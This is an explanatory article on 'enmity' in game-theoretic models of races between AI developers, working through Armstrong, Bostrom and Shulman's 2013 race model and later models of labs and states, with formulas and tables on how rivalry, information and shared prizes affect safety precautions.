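# Enmity between rival AI developers: how much each prefers its own victory to a rival's

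## What enmity between AI developers means

Enmity is a number in mathematical models of competition between AI developers. It measures how much a developer prefers its own success to a rival's when both would be safe. It matters because a developer can often move faster by giving up precautions, and one that strongly prefers winning will give up more. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) introduced the measure. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

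The setting is a race between companies or states to build the first very powerful AI. In practice, a few people decide for each of them. Each developer chooses a safety level s, the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. A reckless developer chooses a low s, which lets it move faster than a careful one and gives it a better chance of coming first.

Precautions slow AI developers down because they take staff and money that could have gone into building faster. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a careful company tests its systems during development, studies their likely effects before release, drops projects that fail and holds back products that aren't ready. This tradeoff is clearest with chips. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economist's model of rival labs,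 one stock of chips has to serve customers, train stronger models and run safety research, so a chip used for one job is unavailable for the others.

Enmity matters only if coming first is worth something. Askell and colleagues note that latecomers to a market can free-ride on the leader's research, and some economists think they often do better than the leader. AI development may also have no endpoint, in which case a developer can hold a lead but never finally win. Treating it as a single race with a single winner is a simplification, which fits best if one advance turns out to be worth far more than those before it.

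The disaster in these models harms everyone, including the winner, but it need not be extinction. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of an accident after which governments ban the technology completely. Every firm in the race would then end up with nothing, however careful it had been.

### The scale

Armstrong and colleagues give a developer a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity. At e = 0, the developer doesn't care who wins as long as there is no disaster. At e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

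When enmity, e, is between 0 and 1, it is the largest risk of disaster that a developer would accept to turn a rival's perfectly safe win into its own. Suppose a developer must choose between letting a rival win in complete safety, which is worth 1 − e to it, and winning itself with a risk of disaster of 1 − s, which is worth s. It takes the gamble whenever 1 − s is smaller than e. With e = 0.1, it would accept a risk of up to 10%, and with e = 0.5, up to 50%. With e = 1, it would accept any risk short of certain disaster. Above 1, it would choose certain disaster for everyone, including itself, over the rival's win, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but do not pursue.

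*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states and assumes that racing to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything of economic value) carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state whose enmity e is below 0.15 would rather let a perfectly careful rival win than run that risk.

A state can reach e = 1 by ordinary strategic reasoning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a case in which the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence. If it builds, it has a 10% chance of losing control of the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. If the United States rates Chinese military dominance as no better than loss of control, its e is 1, and it builds because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. If it rated a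 Chinese win as only half as bad as loss of control, and China were certain to keep control of its system, the two choices would tie. For any e below a half, holding back would be better.

The scale hides something, though. On any other scale of values, enmity is a fraction:

e = (own safe win − safe rival win) / (own safe win − disaster)

Say a company values its own win at 100, a rival's at 40 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity, e, is 60/100, or 0.6. If it comes to see disaster as far worse, at −500, e drops to 60/600, or 0.1, although it wants to beat the rival exactly as much as before. So a low e doesn't require friendliness. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending mankind. Taken literally, the remark puts e close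 to 0 because ending mankind would be so much worse than a Nazi victory, even though Compton plainly had no sympathy for the Nazis.

The fraction can also be high without any hatred. A firm that cares only about its own profit earns nothing whether a rival takes the whole market or a disaster destroys it, so it values the two outcomes equally and e = 1. Real firms are probably rarely that extreme, since rivals often share a market and, as Askell and colleagues insist, the people who run and staff companies care about things other than profit.

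### Dislike, distrust and the prize

Enmity includes any reason for preferring one's own safe win to a rival's, not only dislike. The numerator of the fraction is the gap between winning safely and losing safely, which Roussel and colleagues give the more neutral name "winner's advantage", or W. It accounts for hostility, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how fast a win turns into military power.

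AI developers can race for profit alone, without any enmity. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks as its rival's capability grows, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms in the model race as fast as they can.

Gan estimated how much of the risk in an AI race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In an illustrative scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this period to 69 months. Removing only the commercial contest closes over nine tenths of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. But in Gan's model the labs also hurry because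 each ignores the danger it imposes on others, and the contest's share of the gap depends on which cause is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the full-speed risk is 25%.

Gan chose the strength of the contest behind those figures so that the model's labs would put half their computing power into research. If real labs hurry partly because they dislike or distrust each other, all of that effect would appear in the model as commercial motive.

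Enmity is a preference between safe outcomes, so it differs from distrust, which is a belief about risk. A developer may be content for a rival to succeed and still doubt that the rival would do so safely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expressed something like this at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, when he contrasted Anthropic's record of keeping its commitments with the behaviour of some other companies. His praise for his own firm is weak evidence about its record, but better evidence of what he believes, or at least of what he wants others to believe.

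In a race distrust works just like enmity, and the scale gives the size of the effect. Suppose developer A expects safety sA from itself and sB from its rival B. If A wins, the expected value to A is sA × 1. If B wins, it is sB × (1 − e). Dividing the value of losing by the value of winning gives (1 − e)·sB/sA, and the shortfall from 1 is the enmity that A acts as if it had:

effective enmity = 1 − (1 − e) · sB / sA

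A developer with no enmity (e = 0) that expects safety of 0.9 from itself and 0.6 from its rival has an effective enmity of 1 − 0.6/0.9, or one third. It weighs winning against losing just as a developer with e = 1/3 would if it completely trusted its rival's precautions. With e = 0.4 and the same safety levels, effective enmity is 0.6. At e = 1, distrust adds nothing, because a rival's win is already worth nothing to the developer.

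Two developers can each have e = 0 and still race each other with an effective enmity of a third, if each rates its own safety at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.6. They want the same outcome, and at least one of them is wrong about which is more careful. If A then cuts its precautions to race faster and sA falls to 0.6 as well, its effective enmity falls to 0 and it no longer has a safety reason to prefer its own win. A developer with e = 0 that thinks its rival is more careful has a negative effective enmity, so it should hope to lose.

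Bova and colleagues introduced the term "effective enmity" for a race in which the developers have pledged to give away part of the winnings. Sharing the prize narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it lowers effective enmity, whereas distrust raises it.

One can separate the motives in a thought experiment by removing them one at a time. If the rival signed over a fair share of the profits and the credit, a developer moved only by the prize would stop caring who won. If inspectors also showed that the rival's precautions were as good as the developer's own, distrust would no longer be a reason to prefer winning. Any preference that remained would be enmity in the strict sense: the wish that these people, or this government, not succeed, even safely and with the money split. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects and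 agreeing on common aims. Strictly, building trust reduces distrust, and only agreeing on common aims directly reduces enmity in this sense.

### Nash equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can be used to study whether rivals can slow down together. Its basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone. Roussel and colleagues explain the concept with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Both going to the same shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is.

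In a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is bad for both players. In the usual story, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), two robbers sit in separate cells. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept quiet. For AI developers, racing corresponds to confessing. It is each developer's best choice whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint, where each takes the safer, slower course.

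An assurance game, or stag hunt, has two equilibria. Two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunts the stag if they expect the other to, and otherwise hunts a hare. In the AI version, each developer prefers restraint if it expects its rival to show restraint, and otherwise prefers to race.

A race between AI labs is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would go on racing after all the others had verifiably slowed; if it would rather slow too, the race is an assurance game. People who worry about AI often use the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to a petition by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, who asked Washington to back an international means of slowing development. The signers argued that competitive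 pressure keeps any single lab from slowing alone, but that is true of both games. Katzke and Futerman argue that between states the game is an assurance game, because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that neither side would want to run it alone.

Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt affects what might help. Askell and colleagues point out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but some changes that solve a stag hunt would not solve a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, it can be enough for each side to become confident that the other will hold back. A developer may well have that confidence without trusting that its rival's AI is safe, or trust the AI without having that confidence.

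### The rivals of late 2026

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Chinese developers include Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues report that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

AI developers compete on two levels. Companies want customers and a commercial lead, while governments, above all those of the United States and China, want military and economic power. The levels overlap. Axios describes American labs and policymakers who fear that if only the United States slowed down, China would take the lead in building the most capable systems. A developer's enmity, e, can differ between the levels. An American lab could have a small e toward another American lab and an e near 1 toward a Chinese one, and neither value would determine the rival's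 enmity toward it. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same e to keep the mathematics simple, but noted that one could drop this assumption.

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Such audits might ease distrust among the signers, but they don't change the prize for winning. According to Gan, the accord also sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

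Nobody has measured e directly for any of these developers. That would require the people in charge to state honestly what risk of catastrophe they would run to stop a rival from winning safely, so every kind of evidence is partial. The values in the models are assumptions. Bova and colleagues illustrate theirs with 0.4, and Armstrong and colleagues drew their graphs for 0.5 and 1. In laboratory races such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the experimenters set the payoffs, so the results can show how players respond to a given prize but not what a real developer feels. Founding documents record what people intended, sometimes before much money was involved. Conduct and state policy are more direct evidence, but a lab that rushes out a model looks much the same from outside whether dislike, distrust or money drove it.

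## The original race model: how enmity lowers safety

Nobody knows the value of e for a real developer, but one can calculate the effects of any given value. *Racing to the Precipice* contains the first such calculation, and several later models start from it. Armstrong and colleagues republished the paper in *AI & Society* in 2016, adding a caution to the abstract that the results can guide safer development only if more realistic models confirm them.

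### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is

score = c − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.8 that chooses s = 0.7 scores 0.1. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.5 that chooses s = 0.3 and scores 0.2. The winner's AI then avoids disaster with probability 0.3, because only the winner's precautions count.

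Each team's capability is a random draw, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with recklessness. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions raises a team's score by as much as the full capability gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, while at μ = 5 it raises the score by only a fifth of that gap. Near μ = 0, recklessness decides the race, and in the only equilibrium nobody takes any precautions.

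A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this race and suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. The equilibrium depends on what teams know about capabilities, so they solve the race for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

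### When no team knows any capability

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to a situation in which teams don't know their own capability. Research groups knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since every team is equally ignorant, all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Each time it overtakes a rival, it swaps an outcome worth (1 − e)s for one worth s, a gain of es. On the other side, there was already a 1/n chance that it would win without the cut, and in that case it has taken on an extra risk of ε for nothing. The cut pays as long as

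es/μ > 1/n

and the teams stop cutting when the two sides are equal, which is at

s = μ/(en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Enmity and the number of teams enter only as a product, so doubling the number of teams does the same damage as doubling e.

With two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is zero until e exceeds 0.5. At e = 1, both teams choose s = 0.5. Each team wins half the time, and half of those wins end in disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions.

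The teams can't just promise to be careful, though. If one team kept to s = 1, the other could drop to about 0.82, raising its chance of winning from a half to two thirds and its expected payoff to 0.54. The careful team's expected payoff would be 0.33. With e at 0.5 or below, neither team gains by cheating this way, so neither needs a promise from the other. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams on better terms might agree to leave a dangerous equilibrium, but the teams in their model can't talk, so they can't reach or enforce such an agreement.

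### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability, x, can choose its safety level, s, accordingly. If safety rises linearly with capability, so that s = kx for some fraction k, stronger teams are more careful. This offsets part of their advantage, so teams' scores (capability minus safety) lie closer together than their capabilities. A team that cuts its safety by ε then overtakes every rival up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself.

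The team beats all its rivals if they are all weaker, which has probability (x/μ)^(n−1). Setting the gain from overtaking against the extra risk in races it would have won anyway, and cancelling what appears on both sides, leaves

ek(n − 1) = 1 − k

so that k = 1/(en − e + 1), and the equilibrium is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this comes to s = x/2. The strongest possible team takes s = 0.5, the level every team took when no team had any information, and weaker teams take less. A team with x = 0.1 takes only 0.05, because its low safety matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. But that low safety also brings its score closer to those of stronger teams, which have to cut their own precautions to stay ahead.

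### When every team knows every capability

If capabilities are public, the contest is between the leader and the runner-up. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability and s the leader's safety. To draw level, the runner-up would have to take precautions of only s − Δ. If it did and won, its payoff would be s − Δ. If it stayed behind, its payoff would be (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its own safety until the runner-up is indifferent between the two:

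s − Δ = (1 − e)s

which gives

s = Δ/e

Under public information, enmity (e) is the lead a team needs before it can take full precautions. At e = 0.3, a team that is 0.3 ahead can be perfectly safe, while a team that is 0.1 ahead can reach only one third of that safety level.

Strictly, the race also has less safe equilibria, because a team that is going to lose is no worse off for being reckless, and a more reckless runner-up forces the leader to lower its own safety to stay ahead. A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), supports the choice of Δ/e. Its model adds luck to the race, so that the highest score usually but not always wins. As the role of luck shrinks to zero, the leader's safety tends to Δ/e and the runner-up's to (1 − e)Δ/e.

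The paper also draws a parallel with nuclear weapons. Most countries that could build them know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and don't race. Weak states such as North Korea try only where enmity is high enough. The parallel is loose, because the others hold back largely for fear of retaliation, which the model doesn't include.

### What the formulas give

For two teams and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 1 − 1/(2e) with no information (or zero if that is negative), 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)) with private information, and e − e²/3 with public information. The table gives these values and the equivalent ones for three teams.

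| Teams | Enmity, e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0% | 38% | 14% |

Comparing these percentages is more useful than treating them as forecasts, because they depend on μ, which nobody can measure, and on a safety scale where full precautions lower a developer's score by exactly one unit.

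Lower enmity means lower risk in every column, but how much lower depends a great deal on what the teams know. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 removes all of the risk for two ignorant teams, more than a third of it when capabilities are public, and only a sixth when they are private.

Adding a third team usually raises the risk. When the teams have no information and enmity (e) is 1, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three. At e = 0.5, still with no information, two teams run no risk, but adding a third introduces some.

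The exception is private information, where the risk comes from weak winners and each extra team makes a weak winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%, but at μ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Armstrong and colleagues write that when capability counts for little, more teams will certainly worsen the situation. By their own formula, however, a third team raises the risk at low μ only when e is above one seventh, which is why the bottom rows of the table show a small fall, from 39% to 38%.

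More recent models work differently, but in most of them having more competitors makes the race more dangerous. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) describes one by Bueno de Mesquita, a dean at the University of Chicago, and co-authors, in which the race to human-level AI gets riskier as more firms enter. In Gan's model, if the total danger from the industry doesn't depend on the number of labs, each lab races harder as others join. If each lab instead adds its own fixed danger, labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

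### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team without this information can't tell whether it is weak, with little to lose, or leading with a rival close behind. It has to choose one level of care for all these situations, and that level is higher than the one it would choose after learning the facts.

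Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on enmity, e. With private information, the danger is that all the teams are weak, since only weak teams take large risks. With public information, the danger is that the top two are close. As μ grows, the chance that all the teams are weak falls faster than the chance of a close finish. With two teams, the risk falls roughly as 1/μ² with private information but only as 1/μ with public information. So public information is more dangerous when capability matters a lot and enmity is high. At μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42% with public information and 33% with private.

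The order of the two risks reverses when e is low enough. When capabilities are public, the runner-up stops trying to catch up once it is more than e behind. With less enmity, fewer races are close, and the risk falls almost in proportion to e. There is no such cutoff when capabilities are private, because a strong team never learns that it is comfortably ahead. At μ = 2, the two risks are equal at an e of about 0.29, and below that public capabilities are safer.

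Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that public information is riskier than private only when enmity is high and small leads nearly always decide the race. When luck matters more, private information is riskier even at high enmity, because public information shows closely matched teams that cutting corners on safety would gain them little.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should share more of what they know when enmity is low and capability matters little, and keep it secret when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. But they add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach any agreement.

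Sharing information in this model means sharing knowledge of how capable each team is, not the capability itself. A single transfer of technology that brought two teams level would make Δ zero, and the leader's safety would then be zero too. In Gan's model, perfect openness slows the labs to the pace they would have agreed on together, because they continually publish every finding at once and a lab can't get ahead by rushing. The results differ because the sharing in Gan's model also covers what a team gains by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, but by their own formulas it would need to reduce enmity a good deal to make up for the narrower lead.

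### Enmity close to zero

As enmity (e) approaches zero, the risk also approaches zero when teams have no information or public information, but not when they have private information. With two teams and μ = 1, the risk under private information is 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)), which approaches one third as e approaches zero. Armstrong and colleagues don't remark on this, but it follows from their result.

When e = 0.01, the teams hardly mind who wins. A team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of s = 0.89. It would like to be more careful and would hardly mind losing in itself, but it could lose to a less careful team. At this level of enmity, every team spends nearly all its capability on safety, so all the scores lie between 0 and 0.01. If the team raised its safety by just 0.001, it would fall behind any rival with a capability above 0.8, and a rival between 0.8 and 0.9 takes fewer precautions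 than it does. The team therefore has good reason to distrust its rivals, and this distrust keeps it from being more careful.

At exactly e = 0, full safety by every team is an equilibrium. Each team's payoff is then the winner's safety, whoever wins, and since that is already 1, no team can do better. At any e above zero, the equilibrium fails, starting with the weakest teams. If all others are fully careful, a team with a capability below e gains by cutting safety a little, because it has so little chance of winning otherwise. At e = 0.01, that is only one team in a hundred. But a team slightly stronger than that now risks losing to a less careful one, so it cuts safety too, and the same reasoning extends up to the strongest team.

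This limit depends on the rule that the higher score always wins, however small the gap. In the version by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a tiny increase in care lowers a team's chance of winning only slightly, and safety goes to 1 as enmity goes to zero. They use the term decisiveness for how strongly a lead determines who wins. At a decisiveness of 10, which they treat as high, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time. With that much luck, their formula gives full safety for two teams at e = 0.1 and μ = 1, where the original model gives a risk of 39%. AI development surely involves some luck, so the limit of one third is probably too pessimistic. The motive to take risks to stop a rival remains, though, and it also appears in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models a race over many periods. In that model, a state may deploy a risky technology early partly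 to stop a rival from deploying it more recklessly.

### Unequal enmity

The other assumptions are easier to test one at a time, and the most interesting one to drop is that both teams have the same e. The public-information formula came from the runner-up's indifference, so it uses the runner-up's e, and the leader's own enmity doesn't affect it. Suppose the leader has e = 0.1, the runner-up has e = 0.8, and the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the two swap places, the leader can take full precautions, since the friendly team behind it isn't willing to risk much to catch up. The same calculation works when the race involves luck, in the limit as the luck shrinks to zero.

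So a company's own goodwill makes a race safer only if the company is behind. If it leads, its safety depends on how much the company behind it minds losing. Emery-Xu and colleagues have a related result for states. They assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, on the grounds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocracy than it would against another democracy, because it is responding to a rival that cuts corners.

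### The prize and the disaster

Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from the 2013 model that in theirs a disaster can cost more than a win is worth. That is less of a change than it looks, because a worse disaster simply lowers e. With a safe win worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W and a disaster −C, the fraction for e becomes

e = W/(1 + C)

If a state would get nothing from a rival's win and considers a disaster four times as bad as winning is good, its enmity e is 0.2. The formulas for the race still apply, as long as the disaster is equally bad for every team.

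There is also only one prize, and the winner takes all of it unless the teams have pledged to share it, as in the version by Bova and colleagues. The size of the prize can matter more than the relationship between the rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that bitter enemies developing a new fighter jet or tank would probably not cut many corners, since coming second would do them little harm.

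In the original race, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption as well, by counting the loser's precautions as part of the total. Enmity then lowers safety in another way, because it gives a team less reason to care whether its own system is safe if its rival wins. Two ignorant teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 were perfectly safe in the original race. Their risk is 25% under the new formula if the loser's system contributes as much to the danger as the winner's and luck plays no part. In simulations with public information, a race can be about as dangerous as possible even at low enmity, when the loser's system matters nearly as much as the winner's and small leads are decisive.

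### A single race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams choose their safety levels once, then one team wins and the race ends. Real developers can change their minds, and a lab frightened by its own system might spend far more on safety than it had planned. Roussel and colleagues list the same limits in their own model, and add that a losing team might still go on to build its own system.

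Stafford and colleagues tested some of this with a model in which two states learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, each state can wait, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy a stronger and riskier one. Most of the quantities in the model raise the risk under some conditions and lower it under others, but more enmity either raises the risk or has no effect. This supports the central claim of the 2013 model in a quite different set-up.

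Whether a closer race is more dangerous depends on the level of enmity. At moderate enmity, a state that is behind waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. At high enmity, a capable state that is behind takes the gamble, so the danger falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare the states to runners. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one level with the leader has no need to cheat, but one slightly behind who badly wants to win may take a short cut. In the 2013 model with public information, by contrast, the risk is always greatest when the two are level.

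### Whether safety costs speed

The model's results depend on the assumption that safety slows a team down. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if work on alignment (making an AI do what people intend) slows gains in capability, rival powers will cut it to the minimum. Its formula for a state's security is the state's own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. ψ is a cruder measure than e. The formula leaves out disaster, so safety would fall to the minimum even at ψ = 0, because a state would still want more capability for itself.

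Some precautions don't slow a team down, and may even help it. An AI that reliably follows instructions, for example, is safer in some respects and also easier to sell. In the 2013 model, such precautions replace safety that the teams would otherwise have given up speed for, rather than adding to it. Suppose two ignorant teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 can reach s = 0.3 with no loss of speed. They still end up at s = 0.5, because their reason to trade the last bit of safety for speed hasn't changed. Precautions that don't slow the teams raise safety only if they take it past 0.5 by themselves.

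Reducing the speed that teams lose to safety works much better. Halving the speed lost per unit of safety would have the same effect as doubling μ, and these two teams would take full precautions even though each thinks the other's win is as bad as a disaster. In their longer race, however, Stafford and colleagues find that a modest improvement in safety can raise the total risk by tempting states to deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help. That level is lower when there is more enmity, because states that hate each other were already willing to deploy the dangerous versions.

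## Later models: when low enmity makes mutual restraint stable

Teams in the original race choose their precautions on a sliding scale and can't rely on each other, so they often end up with less safety than they would all like. Later researchers asked when rivals would hold back without being forced to. The answer is easiest to see in a game with only two choices, being careful and racing.

### Two labs, two choices

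Suppose two labs each choose once whether to be careful or to race. A careful lab's safety level, s, is 1, so its AI never causes a disaster. A racing lab's is 0.8. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a lab that races against a careful rival wins 90% of the time. As in the original race, a lab gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if its rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster.

A lab that races against a careful rival wins safely with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The rival wins with probability 0.1, always safely, which adds 0.1 × (1 − e). The lab's expected payoff is therefore 0.82 − 0.1e. The other three cases are calculated the same way.

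| This lab | Its rival | This lab's expected payoff | At e = 0.05 | At e = 0.3 | At e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1 − 0.5e | 0.975 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Races | Careful | 0.82 − 0.1e | 0.815 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Careful | Races | 0.82 − 0.72e | 0.784 | 0.604 | 0.388 |
| Races | Races | 0.8 − 0.4e | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

If the rival is careful, a developer does better by being careful too when 1 − 0.5e > 0.82 − 0.1e, which holds when e is below 0.45. If the rival races, the developer does better by being careful when 0.82 − 0.72e > 0.8 − 0.4e, which holds only when e is below 0.0625.

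When e is below 0.0625, each lab is careful whatever the other does. Between 0.0625 and 0.45, the labs are in an assurance game, where each does what it expects the other to do. Above 0.45, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At e = 0.6, for example, each gets a payoff of 0.56 when both race but would get 0.70 if both were careful.

Racing always adds 40 percentage points to a lab's chance of winning, from 50% to 90% against a careful rival and from 10% to 50% against a racing one. The lower e is, the less a lab values those points. But racing raises the risk of disaster from zero to 18% against a careful rival, and only from 18% to 20% against a racing one.

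The temptation to defect therefore disappears first as enmity falls. When e falls to just below 0.45, a better chance of winning is no longer worth an 18% risk. The fear of being overtaken persists until enmity is much lower, because a lab that is careful while its rival races gives up most of its chance of winning and lowers the risk by only two percentage points. That reduction outweighs the lost chance of winning only when e is below 0.0625.

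In the assurance range, a lab will be careful only if it is confident enough that its rival will be too. It needs to be 84% sure at e = 0.4, 56% at e = 0.3, 31% at e = 0.2, and only 8% at e = 0.1. Lower enmity therefore makes restraint easier to reach even while labs still need some trust in each other.

These thresholds depend on the numbers in the example. Let s be the racing lab's safety level and q its chance of beating a careful rival. Then

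temptation to defect ends at e = q(1 − s)/(q − ½)

fear of being overtaken ends at e = (1 − q)(1 − s)/(s(q − ½))

If racing won only 60% of the time against a careful rival, both labs would be careful at any e below 1, because cutting corners would gain them too little. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to who wins.

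### A pause between states

Roussel and colleagues give two rival states much the same choice, to pause (s = 1) or race to superintelligence (s = 0.85). One state may lead the other by a capability gap, Δ. The gap matters less as σ, which they call technological uncertainty, increases, so the weaker state wins more often. A state values its own safe win at 1 and its rival's safe win at 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, each state loses C.

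Their formulas give the following thresholds for two evenly matched states.

| | W = 1, σ = 0.1 | W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | W = 1, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutual pause is stable if C is at least | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C is at least | 8.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 |

At W = 1, the highest enmity the model allows, a state gets nothing from its rival's safe win. Even then, neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause if a disaster, which both would suffer, is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At W = 0.7, the disaster only has to be 0.8 times as bad.

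The thresholds for enmity, e = W/(1 + C), are the same whether W is 1 or 0.7. A mutual pause is stable when e is below about 0.39, and pausing is best whatever the rival does when e is below about 0.10. These thresholds are close to those for the two labs, 0.45 and 0.0625.

More uncertainty has a larger effect than the drop in W. At σ = 0.2, a mutual pause is stable for e up to 0.57, because breaking the pause raises a state's chance of winning by less.

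Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they play an assurance game. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, which arises only when one state has a clear lead, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races.

For example, suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, the capability gap is 0.2 and C = 2. If both states pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time. If it races while the leader pauses, it wins 38% of the time, with about a 6% risk of disaster. The laggard stops racing only when C reaches 3.6, or 2.2 if W is 0.7. The leader's restraint isn't enough, because the laggard must also consider disaster bad enough to give up the higher chance of winning.

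This model makes a pause more attractive than it would be in reality. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, without risk, and neither loses anything by waiting. A real moratorium might delay superintelligence for decades, so it would appeal less to a government that wanted it soon. Roussel and colleagues also describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ affects only who wins.

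*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on using AI chips to support agreements between states, has a simple model in which mutual restraint preserves the existing balance of power. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race more than 1, and disaster 0. If a state breaks the agreement first, its chance of winning increases with the time its rival takes to notice.

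Suppose winning is worth 2, losing and disaster are both worth nothing, and a race carries a 15% risk of disaster. If its rival notices at once, a state that breaks the agreement has about a 50% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.85 × 2, or 0.85, so it does better to keep the agreement. If slow detection raises its chance of winning to 70%, its expected payoff is 1.19 and it does better to cheat. In this example, quick detection is enough to keep states to the agreement even though they consider defeat as bad as disaster.

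A government's choice depends on how bad it believes a disaster would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded afterwards. This is good evidence that more people are worried, but it doesn't show that any government considers disaster 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The evidence is also mixed, since President Trump revoked one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025.

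### States that learn as they race

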